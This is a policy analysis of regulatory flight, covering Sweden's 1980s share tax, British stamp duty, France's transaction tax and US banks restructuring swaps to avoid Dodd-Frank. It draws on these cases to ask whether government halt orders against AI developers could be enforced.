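# Regulatory flight precedents from finance, crypto, biotech and online gambling, and what they suggest for AI halt orders

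## What regulatory flight is and what counts as reaching it

Regulatory flight means moving a trade, firm, legal entity, equipment or procedure to another country to escape a national rule. Stock traders have done it to avoid a tax, betting companies and crypto exchanges to avoid a ban, and fertility doctors to carry out treatments that their own countries forbid. In each case, ministers, judges or investors face much the same practical question of whether the rule still binds those who left. The question now arises for artificial intelligence because some American lawmakers want the power to order a developer to stop work on a dangerous model, and an obvious objection is that the developer would move the work to another country.

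Lawyers and economists more often talk about regulatory arbitrage, which is broader than regulatory flight. A bank can practise arbitrage without moving anything abroad, by redrafting a loan as a contract that the rule doesn't cover. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" about what the term describes, traces it to arguments over offshore finance in the deregulation era, and complains that people who stretch it to all legal avoidance end up fatalistic about regulation in general. In regulatory flight, something or somebody crosses a border because of a rule. Motive can be hard to prove, since firms also move for cheap electricity or low taxes, and few say they are leaving to avoid a regulator.

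### What moves, and between which countries

To say that "the firm left" hides a lot. Usually only a part of the business goes, and it matters which part:

- The transaction: a broker sends an order for a share to a foreign exchange, and nobody changes desks.
- The headquarters: the chief executive and the board move to another city, while most of the staff stay put.
- The legal entity that signs the contract: traders in New York agree a deal, and a subsidiary in London signs it.
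- The machines: an owner loads computers into shipping containers and plugs them in across the border.
- The researcher: a scientist takes a post in a country where the experiment is legal.
- The patient or customer: a couple flies abroad for a treatment that doctors at home may not give.

A company can change where it signs contracts in an afternoon, but moving a warehouse full of machines takes far longer and leaves freight papers and electricity bills that investigators can find.

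Regulatory flight involves up to three countries. The home state is the country whose rule the activity left to escape. The host state is the country the activity moved to. A market state is a country where the relocated business has customers. If an online casino leaves country A for an island, B, and sells to gamblers in country C, then A is the home state, B is the host state and C is a market state. If the casino also keeps taking bets from residents of A, then A is also a market state and is in a much stronger position, because the gamblers, their banks and their internet providers are still inside its borders.

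### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers separate a state's power to make a rule about conduct abroad (prescriptive jurisdiction) from its power to enforce the rule there (enforcement jurisdiction). The classic authority on both is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose when Turkey prosecuted an officer of a French ship over a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to people and acts outside their territory. It also held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule of custom or treaty permits it.

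In practice, the limits on rule-making have been stricter than the court's view implied. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* explains that states normally rely on an accepted link to the conduct, such as their territory, the nationality of the person acting or a threat to their own security, and that these links rest on the idea of a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. The bar on enforcement abroad has held up better. A state may not send its officers into another country to arrest a fugitive, seize evidence or inspect a building unless that country consents. Some states have done so anyway, but a system of regulation can't depend on doing so. Israel abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentina, and the United States abducted a suspect from Mexico, after which the US Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the abduction did not prevent a trial.

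So a rule can lawfully apply to a firm abroad and still be what Ryngaert calls "dead-letter". To enforce it, the state can get the host state's help, for example through extradition, the formal surrender of an accused person by one state to another. Otherwise it must use something within its own borders that the firm still wants or needs, such as a bank account, a supplier, customers, or an executive who has to change planes there.

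According to *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, the UK's Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 companies, many of them based entirely overseas. It allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and bailiffs can sell those assets. If it has none, Ofcom has to find people and property abroad and then needs a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Ofcom says some providers have deliberately arranged themselves to frustrate this, for instance by incorporating in places where companies have to register little information. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, a British court can make internet providers block a site within the UK, but neither the court nor Ofcom can shut it down worldwide.

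Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* reports that the American forum 4chan refused to pay UK penalties, including £450,000 for failing to introduce age checks. 4chan and another site, Kiwi Farms, have also sued, and The Record quotes their argument that they operate "fully in compliance with the laws of the United States". This isn't flight, because 4chan is an American site and had no need to leave Britain, but a firm that had left and taken everything with it would be in about the same position.

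### Connecting factors

A connecting factor is the fact that brings someone under a rule, such as the broker's or customer's location, the asset, the owner, or a person's nationality. The term comes from private international law, which courts use to decide which country's law governs a dispute between private parties. Siehr (2012), in *Connecting Factors (PIL)*, divides the factors into personal ones, like nationality, and territorial ones, like a company's seat or an object's location.

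The more useful part of Siehr's account for flight is about when a connection to a place's law is determined. Some connections are fixed at a single moment. Unless the parties choose otherwise, a contract is governed by the law of the place where the party who owes the main performance lived when the contract was signed, even if that party later moves. Other connections change with the facts. When a person who receives maintenance payments settles in a new country, that country's law applies from that day.

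The same distinction applies to regulation. If a tax depends on using a local broker, a trader can avoid it by using a foreign one. If a ban depends on citizenship, it applies wherever the citizen goes, and Ryngaert describes this use of nationality as largely uncontested. If a licence depends on where the customer is, the supplier gains no legal advantage by moving. A rule can also depend on ownership. The United States applies some of its sanctions to foreign subsidiaries that Americans control, and has continued to do so despite protests from other governments. Under a ground of jurisdiction that Ryngaert calls anti-evasion, a state may also regulate someone who sets up an artificial vehicle abroad to get around domestic law. States seldom rely on it, and in Ryngaert's view it does not cover honest dealings between foreigners who have no other tie to the regulating state.

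Lawmakers can therefore choose a connecting factor that is hard to move, such as citizenship. This lets them write a rule that covers people who leave, but they still need a way to enforce it. A citizen living abroad may break the law every day with little consequence until the authorities there are willing to make an arrest or the citizen wants to come home.

### Four tests of reach, and the delay

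A state reaches a firm that has moved when it gains control of the people, the money or the activity itself, or gets the firm to comply. These are separate achievements, and a headline that a government "caught up with" a runaway company could refer to any of them.

A state reaches the people when it gets the founders, managers or traders into custody or before a court. It reaches the money when it collects a tax or fine or seizes assets. It gets the firm's compliance when the firm changes its conduct to fit the rule, for example by taking out a licence or turning away customers. It reaches the activity it wanted to stop when the total amount of that activity falls, whoever is doing it. The share of the activity that continues outside the rule is called leakage.

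Delay is the time from the start of the conduct a state objected to until the state reached the person, firm or activity. This makes delays longer than if they were counted from the first indictment, but harmful conduct does harm from the first day. Delay is measured separately for each kind of reach.

A hypothetical firm shows why the tests must be kept separate. Corvane runs a website where ordinary people place large bets on currencies. When country A bans such bets, Corvane re-registers in country B the same week and keeps serving A's residents. Fourteen months after the ban, prosecutors in A seize $30 million that Corvane kept with a payment company there. Thirty-eight months after the ban, police in a third country arrest the founder at an airport and extradite her to A, where she pleads guilty. Three months later, Corvane settles, closing the account of every resident of A and letting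 a monitor check that the accounts stay closed.

The state has now reached the people, the money and the firm's compliance, all in under three and a half years. Meanwhile, two of Corvane's engineers have quit and opened a copy of the site from country D. By month 46, residents of A are betting 80% as much as they did before the ban, a leakage rate of 80%. The prosecution succeeded, but the state has mostly failed to stop the betting itself.

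A government can also curb an activity without punishing the person behind it. It might persuade banks to refuse payments to a site, and the site might decline while its owner pays no penalty and admits no wrongdoing. Whether that counts as failure depends on what the rule was for. A finance ministry that loses a tax base mainly wants the money. A ban on something dangerous is mainly meant to stop the activity, and arrests and fines are useful mostly when they help do that.

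### The cases nobody writes down

All evidence of this kind has a selection problem. Journalists cover a famous company's departure, and prosecutors put out a press release when the police arrest a famous fugitive. But a firm that considered leaving and then stayed produces hardly any record, and neither does a small firm that left and that no one pursued.

These gaps bias the evidence in opposite directions. Leaving out the firms that stayed makes flight look easier and more common than it is. Moving is expensive, and Nabilou (2017), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Hedge Fund Regulation*, points out that arbitrage has costs even for hedge funds, which are notorious for exploiting differences between national rules. States look more effective than they are when the small firms that nobody pursued are missing. Case selection adds to this bias, because prosecutors have good reason to prefer defendants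 who have local assets or travel often. Recent departures make states look less effective, since a state that has not reached a firm after one year may still reach it after five. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

By March 2026 Ofcom had issued 16 fines against six companies under a law that covers more than 100,000. Those six cases give some evidence of what happens once a regulator picks a target, but not of how many other companies obey the law or how many ignore it unnoticed. Several of the fines were not yet due, so a payment rate calculated that month would have been misleadingly low.

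For the same reason, the share of well-known fugitives whom states eventually reached is a poor estimate of the odds that they will reach the next one. Individual cases are better evidence of how governments reach fugitives, including which methods they used, what they got hold of, and how long that took.

### What a halt order would demand

A halt order is a binding government instruction to an AI developer to stop a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or a line of development. To obey, the developer would have to stop the work on every machine it controls, in any country, and prevent its affiliates (separate companies under the same ownership) from continuing it. It could not hand the unfinished model to someone else or restart the work under a new name.

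The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create orders of roughly this kind. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the threshold for a covered model at more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a fresh finding, so a state that took years to reach a developer that had fled would act far too late.

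The bill is plainly drafted with evasion in mind. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, their successors and anyone else who knowingly joined in, and it would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators up to ten years in prison. But enforcement would depend on American courts, which would need a person or some property within their reach. In September 2026 LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending in committee. A second proposal, described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order that AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm be slowed or shut down, with the emphasis on systems already in use.

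The closest thing to a real AI halt order so far came on June 12, 2026, and it used export law. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the order but announced the same day that it was cutting off both models for all customers, including American ones. The order restricted access to finished models but did not restrict training, and Anthropic did not try to leave.

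## Sweden's securities tax and the move of trading abroad

From 1984 to 1991, Sweden taxed share trades that went through Swedish brokerage firms. Investors could easily avoid the tax by buying the same shares through a broker in London. This was legal, so the Swedish authorities could not prosecute them or collect any tax on those trades.

*Throwing sand in the gears*, by Barr and Sellin, who both worked at Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, calls the episode about as close to a controlled experiment as economics gets. The government began taxing different assets on different dates, changed the rates several times within a few years and then abolished the taxes, so researchers can compare trading before, during and after.

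### A tax on brokers

According to Barr and Sellin, the government mainly wanted money to reduce its deficit, but trade unions also resented high pay in a financial sector that they considered unproductive. Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, trace the tax's design partly to that resentment. The politicians behind the tax objected to how much bright young people earned from trading but had little against trading itself, so they taxed the brokers' services directly. Parliament approved the tax over the finance ministry's objections.

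The tax changed several times:

- January 1984: the buyer and the seller of shares each pay 0.5% of the value of the trade.
- July 1986: the government doubles the rate to 1% each.
- January 1989: it extends the tax to debt instruments, such as government bonds, at much lower rates.
- April 1990: it removes the tax on debt after fifteen months.
- January 1991: it halves the tax on shares, and in December it abolishes it.

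If one investor sold another a million kronor of Volvo shares through Stockholm brokers in 1984, each owed 5,000 kronor in tax, for a total of 10,000. After July 1986, each owed 10,000, for a total of 20,000. A single investor who bought the shares and later sold them at the same price owed the same total at each rate. Trades made through London brokers with no Swedish firm involved were untaxed. At the 1986 rate, a foreign fund therefore gained by moving its trading to London if the extra cost of buying and selling there was below 2% of the shares' value.

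Swedish residents found the tax harder to avoid. Campbell and Froot explain that a resident had to set up a home or company abroad to avoid using a Swedish broker, and that money moved offshore was charged three times the tax on a purchase and sale. At the 1986 rate, the charge on a million kronor was 60,000 kronor, so a resident had to buy and sell the whole holding more than three times before moving it offshore saved money.

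### How much of the trading left

Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, studied Swedish share returns from 1980 to 1987 and found that a large proportion of trading went to London when the combined tax rate rose to 2%. *Financial Transactions Taxes*, a paper from Canada's parliamentary library, reports that 60% of trading in the 11 most heavily traded share classes moved. Those classes made up half of all Swedish share trading, so 30% of the total had moved.

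Estimates of how much of the trading took place outside Sweden in 1990 vary. Persaud (2017) says half did, in *Improving Resilience, Increasing Revenue*, which argues for extending Britain's tax on share purchases. Campbell and Froot use central bank data on large Swedish companies, counting trades in Stockholm, London and New York, and give separate figures for unrestricted shares, which foreigners could own.

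| Source | What it counts | Share of trading outside Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| *Financial Transactions Taxes* | All Swedish shares, after the 1986 increase | 30% |
| *Financial Transactions Taxes* | All Swedish shares, 1990 | More than 50% |
| Persaud | Swedish shares, 1990 | 50% |
| Campbell and Froot | Large companies, average, 1990 | 44% |
| Campbell and Froot | Large companies, unrestricted shares only, average, 1990 | 58% |

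Much of the spread probably comes from which shares each source counts. The averages also hide big differences between companies. Only 27% of trading in Ericsson, the most actively traded company, took place in Stockholm in 1988.

These figures don't prove that the tax caused the whole move. London was drawing business from all over Europe at the time, and *Financial Transactions Taxes* reports that about a third of trading in French and German public companies also took place there. France and Germany taxed share trades too, though at lower rates, so they don't show what would have happened to Sweden without a tax. Campbell and Froot's data don't show where Swedish shares traded before the tax, because they begin in 1988, four years after it took effect.

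Campbell and Froot found better evidence in Frank Russell Securities' records of trades by large American institutions. In 1987 these institutions paid tax of 1.36% of a Swedish holding's value to buy and sell it, about two-thirds of the full 2%. By 1990 they paid 0.26%, or 13% of the full amount, although the official rate had not changed. They had stopped using Swedish brokers or had moved their trades to London and New York.

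The move abroad took about three years, even though the law had allowed it from the first day. Campbell and Froot suggest that foreign firms needed time to build up the staff and expertise to trade Swedish shares. The return was slow too. Stockholm's average share of trading in the large companies reached its lowest point, 52%, in 1991, after the government had halved the tax. It recovered to 56% in 1992. The rebound was larger for unrestricted shares, from 40% to 50%.

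Sweden's capital controls also kept some trading from moving abroad, because they made it hard for residents to take their money out of the country. The government lifted the controls while the tax on local brokers was still in force. Barr and Sellin report that a large part of the trade in Swedish shares went to New York, London and Oslo, and that this became especially evident after the controls ended.

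### Trades that moved, stopped or changed form

A fall in Stockholm's turnover can mean that people traded elsewhere or that they traded less. Foreigners mostly traded elsewhere. The American institutions in the Russell data kept trading Swedish shares at about the same pace, relative to their other holdings, while paying less and less of the tax. Campbell and Froot infer that Swedes more often gave up trades altogether, because trading in the shares that only Swedes could own stayed in Stockholm to a much greater extent.

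Estimates of the tax's total effect usually combine trading that moved abroad with trading that stopped. Barr and Sellin cite work by Lindgren and Westlund which implies that cutting the tax from 2% to 1% would have raised trading volume by 50% to 70%. Campbell and Froot object that such studies don't adequately account for investors' other options. If trading can move to London, the volume measured in Sweden will be very sensitive to a tax even when investors trade as much as before.

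The difference matters for judging whether the tax worked. The government justified the tax in its bill partly by arguing that it would discourage short-term speculation and steady the markets. Moving the same speculation to London would not achieve that. Barr and Sellin used daily data from 1975 to 1995 to test whether the tax affected the volatility of share prices. In a first version of their model, the tax appeared to have made prices more volatile, but the effect disappeared once they allowed for how often extreme price changes occur. Umlauf also found no decline in volatility.

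The tax on shares raised about 4 billion kronor in 1988, according to *Financial Transactions Taxes*. But when investors traded less in Sweden and share prices fell, the state collected less capital gains tax, and the paper says this loss almost cancelled out that revenue.

The tax on debt went much worse, and hardly any of that trading went abroad. The rates were tiny, but accounts of them are easy to misread. Barr and Sellin give 0.015% for each buyer or seller of a bond with at least five years left to run, and 0.0005% for debt with less than 45 days left. Campbell and Froot give 0.03% for the longer bonds, which is the same rate applied to both a purchase and a sale. They also mention a maximum of 0.15% for debt instruments, which is hard to reconcile with either figure and may be a misplaced decimal point.

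Barr and Sellin report that turnover in the money market, where banks and companies trade short-term debt, fell from about 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989. They attribute this 70% drop largely to the tax. Campbell and Froot report that in the tax's first week, bond trading was 85% below its average in the summer of 1987, and trading in futures (standard contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) was down 98%. Some of the fall in futures had come earlier, as traders anticipated the tax.

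Most of the lost business had moved into other contracts inside Sweden, so the state would have lost the tax revenue even if every trader had stayed in Stockholm. Traders replaced futures with forward-rate agreements, private contracts that fix an interest rate in advance and do almost the same job. They also turned to debentures, company debt that the tax did not cover, and to variable-rate notes, which they could trade without a broker. The finance ministry had expected 1.5 billion kronor a year from the debt tax and collected about 50 million, roughly 3% of the forecast.

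### Britain taxes the share

Campbell and Froot sum up the Swedish problem with an example: "There is no perfect substitute for a share of Volvo." But a London broker is an almost perfect substitute for a Stockholm one. Britain's stamp duty, which dates from 1694, is tied to the share rather than the broker. Buyers pay it, currently at 0.5%, on the legal transfer of shares in British companies.

Persaud (2012), in *The Economic Consequences of the EU Proposal for a Financial Transaction Tax*, describes a Chinese investor who buys a British share through a French bank in New York. The investor still has to pay the duty, because otherwise Britain will not recognise the change of ownership and the investor can't claim dividends or enforce the purchase. Britain can collect the duty without help from China, France or the United States because it controls the legal record of who owns the company,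 which the buyer needs. Britain applies similar reasoning when it licenses gambling, but bases its authority on where the customer is.

In the Russell data, the American institutions that had cut their Swedish tax to 13% of the official amount by 1990 paid close to the full 0.5% British duty when they traded British shares directly. The duty raised £3.3 billion in the year to April 2016, about half of it from investors outside Britain, according to Persaud's 2017 paper. For much of the time since collection became electronic, a company based in Belgium, which then had no comparable tax, collected most of the duty automatically when trades settled.

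Investors have still found ways to pay less duty. One is the American depositary receipt, a certificate that represents a foreign share held by a bank. Americans can trade the receipts while the British share stays in the bank's name. Britain charges 1.5%, three times the normal rate, when shares go into such a scheme, but later trades in the receipts are free of duty. Campbell and Froot calculate that receipts accounted for 16% of combined trading in British shares and receipts in the second half of 1992. Investors can also use derivatives, contracts whose value follows a share's price, without owning the share.

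Other trading escapes the duty because Parliament or the tax authorities let it. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at quoted prices, are exempt, and Persaud estimates that firms now claim this exemption on 40% to 50% of turnover. In the early 1990s the British authorities also did not try to collect the paperless version of the duty on trades between two foreign investors, for practical reasons, even though it covered those trades.

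A company could move its legal seat out of Britain to free its shareholders from the duty. Persaud thinks few would. Shareholders pay the duty, while the company would have to weigh how moving would affect its corporation tax, legal protections and access to public grants.

### France's version

France introduced a similar tax in August 2012. It applies to purchases of shares in companies headquartered in France with a market value above €1 billion, wherever the trade happens. According to AMAFI's *Taxe sur les transactions financières* (2025), the rate was 0.2% at first, then 0.3% from 2017 and 0.4% from April 2025. AMAFI represents firms in the French financial markets and has an interest in keeping the tax low.

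Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, compared French shares with similar untaxed ones, mainly Dutch, and found that trading no longer moved across borders as it had under earlier taxes. Investors had easier ways to avoid the tax, such as contracts for differences, which pay the change in a share's price in cash, so nobody has to buy the share. The sharpest response Coelho measured was a drop in high-frequency trading on the exchanges.

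The biggest gap in the French tax is deliberate, as it applies only to the shares an investor has gained by the end of the day. Someone who buys €1 million of shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon owes nothing, while someone who keeps them overnight owes €4,000 at the current rate. Capelle-Blancard (2024), in *La taxation des transactions financières*, estimates that the tax reaches only 15% of trades. The other 85% is weak evidence of flight, because French law exempts most of it wherever it takes place. Foreign investors pay about half of the revenue, and it would have been hard to collect that share from them through a tax on French brokers.

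The evidence on volumes is mixed. AMAFI summarises three earlier studies as finding a lasting fall of about 10% in trading of the taxed shares, while Persaud's 2017 paper puts it at around 20%. After the 2025 increase, AMAFI found that trading in the taxed French shares fell below its level at the start of the year, while trading in large German, Spanish, Italian and British companies stayed above its starting level. Smaller French companies, which the tax doesn't cover, also did well. But American tariff announcements shook markets in the same week that the new rate began, and AMAFI accepts that it can't attribute the whole difference to the tax. Deputies who want to widen the tax say, in an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, that the increase had no effect on trading at all. AMAFI has an interest in the outcome, but its account is more credible on this point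 because it at least compares France with other countries.

The French tax has raised modest revenue. Coelho reports that the French government expected €500 million in 2013, and also describes shortfalls against official forecasts. Persaud later reported about €740 million a year. In 2017 France's Court of Auditors concluded, in a passage quoted in an Assemblée nationale document, that the tax did raise money but had achieved none of its three original aims.

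### Whether Sweden's tax or its design failed

Swedish politicians have often treated the episode as a warning against taxing trades at all. Anders Borg, finance minister from 2006 to 2014, pointed to Stockholm's losses when he argued against a European transaction tax. Barr and Sellin report that the government bill that repealed the share tax in 1991 cited the integration of international markets, the need for national exchanges to compete, and the harm to small investors and small companies. The budget was in balance by then, which made the revenue easier to give up.

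Persaud replies that the Swedish tax was "fatally flawed" because it did not tax the transfer of ownership. Under a stamp duty, buyers in London would have had to pay the tax to get legal title to their shares. Persaud adds that Swedes in the 1980s could open accounts in London with no questions asked, but banks now have to identify an account's real owner and tax authorities exchange that information.

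On shares, the evidence favours Persaud. The same American institutions avoided most of a tax on Swedish brokers but paid nearly all of a tax on British shares. Campbell and Froot mention results like Sweden's from other taxes that depended on where people traded. A Finnish share tax sent much trading to London, and a Tokyo tax on futures sent business to Osaka and Singapore. But Persaud probably exaggerates how easily Swedes themselves could move their trading abroad. The charge on money moved offshore was steep, and Campbell and Froot find that Swedish investors mostly responded by trading less.

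The failure of the debt tax is harder to blame on the decision to levy it through brokers. A tax on registered ownership would not have covered a forward-rate agreement, because it transfers no bond to anyone. Persaud accepts that derivatives need a different basis for taxation and proposes to tax them according to where their owner lives. This would require reliable information about owners, much of it from foreign banks and governments. Campbell and Froot expect even a British-style tax to become less effective over time as investors find new substitutes, unless the government keeps extending the tax to those substitutes.

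## American banks, swaps and the removal of parent guarantees

After the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks moved many of their derivatives outside the scope of new American rules, with less upheaval than when share trading left Stockholm. The traders often stayed at their desks. The banks changed which company in the group signed the contract and whether the parent company in New York guaranteed it.

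The United States was the home state and Britain the main host state. Because the banks kept their headquarters in the United States, American officials could always reach their executives and money. The difficulty was deciding how far a rule should apply to a corporate group's foreign affiliates.

### Why Congress wanted reach abroad

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, often for years. In an interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. A credit default swap works more like insurance, as the seller pays out if a borrower defaults. A swap dealer is a firm, usually a large bank, that offers swaps to customers and trades them with other dealers.

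A bank's London affiliate may sign swaps under a parent guarantee, which is the parent company's promise to pay what the affiliate owes if the affiliate runs out of money. Greenberger (2018) writes in *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks' Regulatory Alchemy* that such guarantees had been commonplace since 1992. Greenberger is a law professor and a former official at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American regulator of swaps, and argues strongly for stricter rules.

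The insurer AIG showed how losses on swaps sold abroad could reach an American parent company. Its American subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold many of its credit default swaps through a London office, with a guarantee from AIG. After enormous losses on the swaps, AIG's credit rating was downgraded, and its trading partners demanded collateral that it could not provide. The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013) puts the support that kept AIG from defaulting at more than $112.5 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and nearly $70 billion from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

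Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Many standard swaps had to go through a clearing house, a company that stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both. Some also had to trade on open electronic venues. The swap rules applied to activity abroad only if it had a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, American commerce, or if it broke CFTC rules against evasion.

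### How the banks removed the guarantee

In July 2013 the CFTC set out which foreign activity met that test. It treated a foreign affiliate much like an American bank if an American parent guaranteed its swaps. It did the same for "affiliate conduits", which sign swaps with foreign customers and pass the risk to the parent through matching swaps.

The CFTC defined a guarantee fairly broadly. A passage quoted in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule* (Berkovitz, 2020) includes other formal arrangements that support an affiliate's ability to pay, because "the substance, rather than the form" should decide. But a general belief that a New York parent would rescue its London affiliate did not count without some such arrangement.

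The CFTC knew that this belief was often correct. In the same document, it noted that the investment bank Bear Stearns had lent money to two struggling Cayman Islands funds in 2007 without any legal duty to support them. The agency also warned that American companies might cover a foreign affiliate's losses to protect their reputations.

Footnote 563 of the guidance allowed a foreign dealer to rely on a written declaration that the affiliate it was trading with had no American guarantee. On August 19, 2013, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes the industry's standard contracts, published a form letter that let the affiliate make this declaration just by ticking a box.

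Banks had been preparing since at least March 2012, when Goldman Sachs asked clients for standing permission to move their swaps between its affiliates around the world, according to the Reuters investigation *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015). A derivatives lawyer told Levinson that by mid-2014 the five biggest American banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new terms or find another bank, according to the fund's lawyer.

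Some banks also used American staff to arrange, negotiate and execute swaps in the United States, then assigned the contracts to foreign affiliates that had no parent guarantee. The banks maintained that the American rules didn't apply to these swaps either.

### One swap, with and without a guarantee

Suppose an American bank's London affiliate agrees to a ten-year swap with a French bank. Both are large enough in the American market to have registered with the CFTC as dealers. They calculate payments on a notional amount of €100 million, which neither side hands over. The French bank pays a fixed 2% a year and the affiliate pays a variable rate. In a year when the variable rate is 3%, the affiliate owes €3 million and the French bank owes €2 million, so the affiliate pays the difference of €1 million.

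Under the 2013 guidance, the guarantee made the following difference:

| Duty or protection | With a parent guarantee | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Send standard swaps to a clearing house | Applies | Falls away |
| Trade certain swaps on an open electronic venue | Applies | Falls away |
| Exchange collateral on swaps that don't go through a clearing house | Applies | Falls away |
| Publish the price soon after the trade | Applies | Falls away |
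| Report the trade to a central database | Applies | Still applies |
| Capital, risk management and compliance duties of a registered dealer | Apply | Still apply |
| French bank's claim if the affiliate fails | Against the affiliate and its parent | Against the affiliate only |

Where a duty applied, the CFTC could let a dealer meet it by following comparable foreign rules, an arrangement it called substituted compliance. If the French bank had been American, the American rules would have covered the swap even without a guarantee.

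If the affiliate fails after three years, when markets expect the variable rate to stay at 3%, the French bank loses €1 million a year for the next seven years, worth about €6.2 million at the time of the failure. It can claim that sum from the parent in New York if the parent guaranteed the swap. Otherwise, it bears whatever it can't recover from collateral or the failed affiliate. But if the parent pays anyway, as Bear Stearns did when it chose to support its funds, the loss reaches New York just as it would have with a guarantee.

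### How much business moved

The most quoted figure is the hardest to check. Levinson writes that "certain" American swaps markets lost 95% of their trading volume in less than two years, but does not name them. Greenberger repeats the number while acknowledging that some people have questioned Levinson's figures and that a fully accurate count is difficult.

Levinson cites ISDA data on trading between dealers in euro interest-rate swaps, which showed American banks' recorded monthly volume falling from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion by August 2014. According to Levinson's reporting, the banks were trading as vigorously as before, but their London affiliates' trades were now recorded as European.

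The best evidence on where dealers traded comes from clearing-house records for January 2013 to September 2014, which Benos, Payne and Vasios (2020) used in *Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity*. They studied the American rule that certain swaps must trade on open venues, which opened in October 2013 and became compulsory for those swaps in February 2014. Among dealers with trading desks in several countries, the American desks' share of euro swap trading with other dealers fell from 25% to 5%.

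Dollar swaps and trades with customers showed no such shift. Customers had little reason to leave, since the new venues made dealers compete. Customers' trading costs in the dollar swaps covered by the rule fell by about $3–6 million a day relative to the euro swaps. Benos and colleagues suggest that dealers moved their euro trading to keep control over whom they dealt with and to shut out new competitors. They say the pattern is consistent with dealers avoiding the rule, "although not direct proof".

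The study tracks where trading desks are located, not whether guarantees were removed, and a desk can move without any change to a guarantee. All the swaps in the clearing-house records had been cleared, so the trades that moved avoided the American trading venues but still had clearing, one of the main protections Congress wanted.

In *Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform*, Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues (2021) used Federal Reserve filings on the foreign subsidiaries of five American banks. In 2010 Citigroup held almost all its interest-rate swaps in the United States, but by the end of 2015 it held more than 60% of them abroad. The five banks' foreign subsidiaries together held over $45 trillion in notional value, which is a measure of activity. The possible losses were far smaller, as the €100 million swap illustrates.

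These filings don't show which subsidiaries had guarantees. The stronger evidence of regulatory flight is that banks held more swaps in countries that were slower to adopt similar reforms. Clearing, capital and collateral rules abroad seemed to deter them, but electronic trading rules showed little sign of doing so. This differs from the London evidence, in which a trading rule appears to have driven the move. This may be because Benos and colleagues studied a sudden shift in trading between dealers in one market, while Gandré and colleagues studied the banks' whole stock of interest-rate swaps. In the 2024 version of their study, Gandré and colleagues conclude that American banks moved up to 60% of their privately negotiated derivatives activity abroad.

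### The regulator's response

CFTC staff learned in early 2014 that banks were removing parent guarantees. In July the agency wrote to five banks for more information, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. By September the Treasury was asking whether the change really ended the parents' exposure, Treasury & Risk (2014) reported.

The CFTC had the legal authority to apply its swap rules abroad. Three industry groups sued to stop it, but a federal court rejected most of their claims in 2014 because Congress had clearly given the rules foreign reach. The court did order the agency to redo some of its cost-benefit analysis.

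In a London speech in June 2015, the CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, proposed that American rules apply to a foreign affiliate if the parent included the affiliate's results in its consolidated accounts, even without a guarantee. Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* quotes him as calling this line "both reasonable and very bright".

The CFTC adopted the test in May 2016, but only for collateral on swaps that don't go through a clearing house. That was 33 months after ISDA's letter, and by Greenberger's count the rule covered only part of one of thirteen kinds of swap regulation. The agency then allowed dealers to follow Japan's collateral rules from September 2016 and the European Union's from October 2017. Greenberger considers both sets of rules much weaker than the American rule and says they in effect cancelled it for the foreign affiliates.

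In October 2016 the CFTC proposed to extend the consolidation test to its other swap rules and to cover swaps that American staff arranged in the United States for a foreign affiliate. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump took office in January 2017, and in July 2020 it adopted a much narrower one.

The 2020 rule counts an arrangement as a guarantee only if the other party to the swap has a legal right to claim payment from the guarantor. The CFTC also dropped the provisions on affiliate conduits and decided to disregard the presence of American staff. It created a new category for large foreign subsidiaries that posed a significant risk, but exempted those already supervised by the Federal Reserve or by a foreign bank regulator with comparable standards. The agency had predicted that the category would cover "few, if any" firms.

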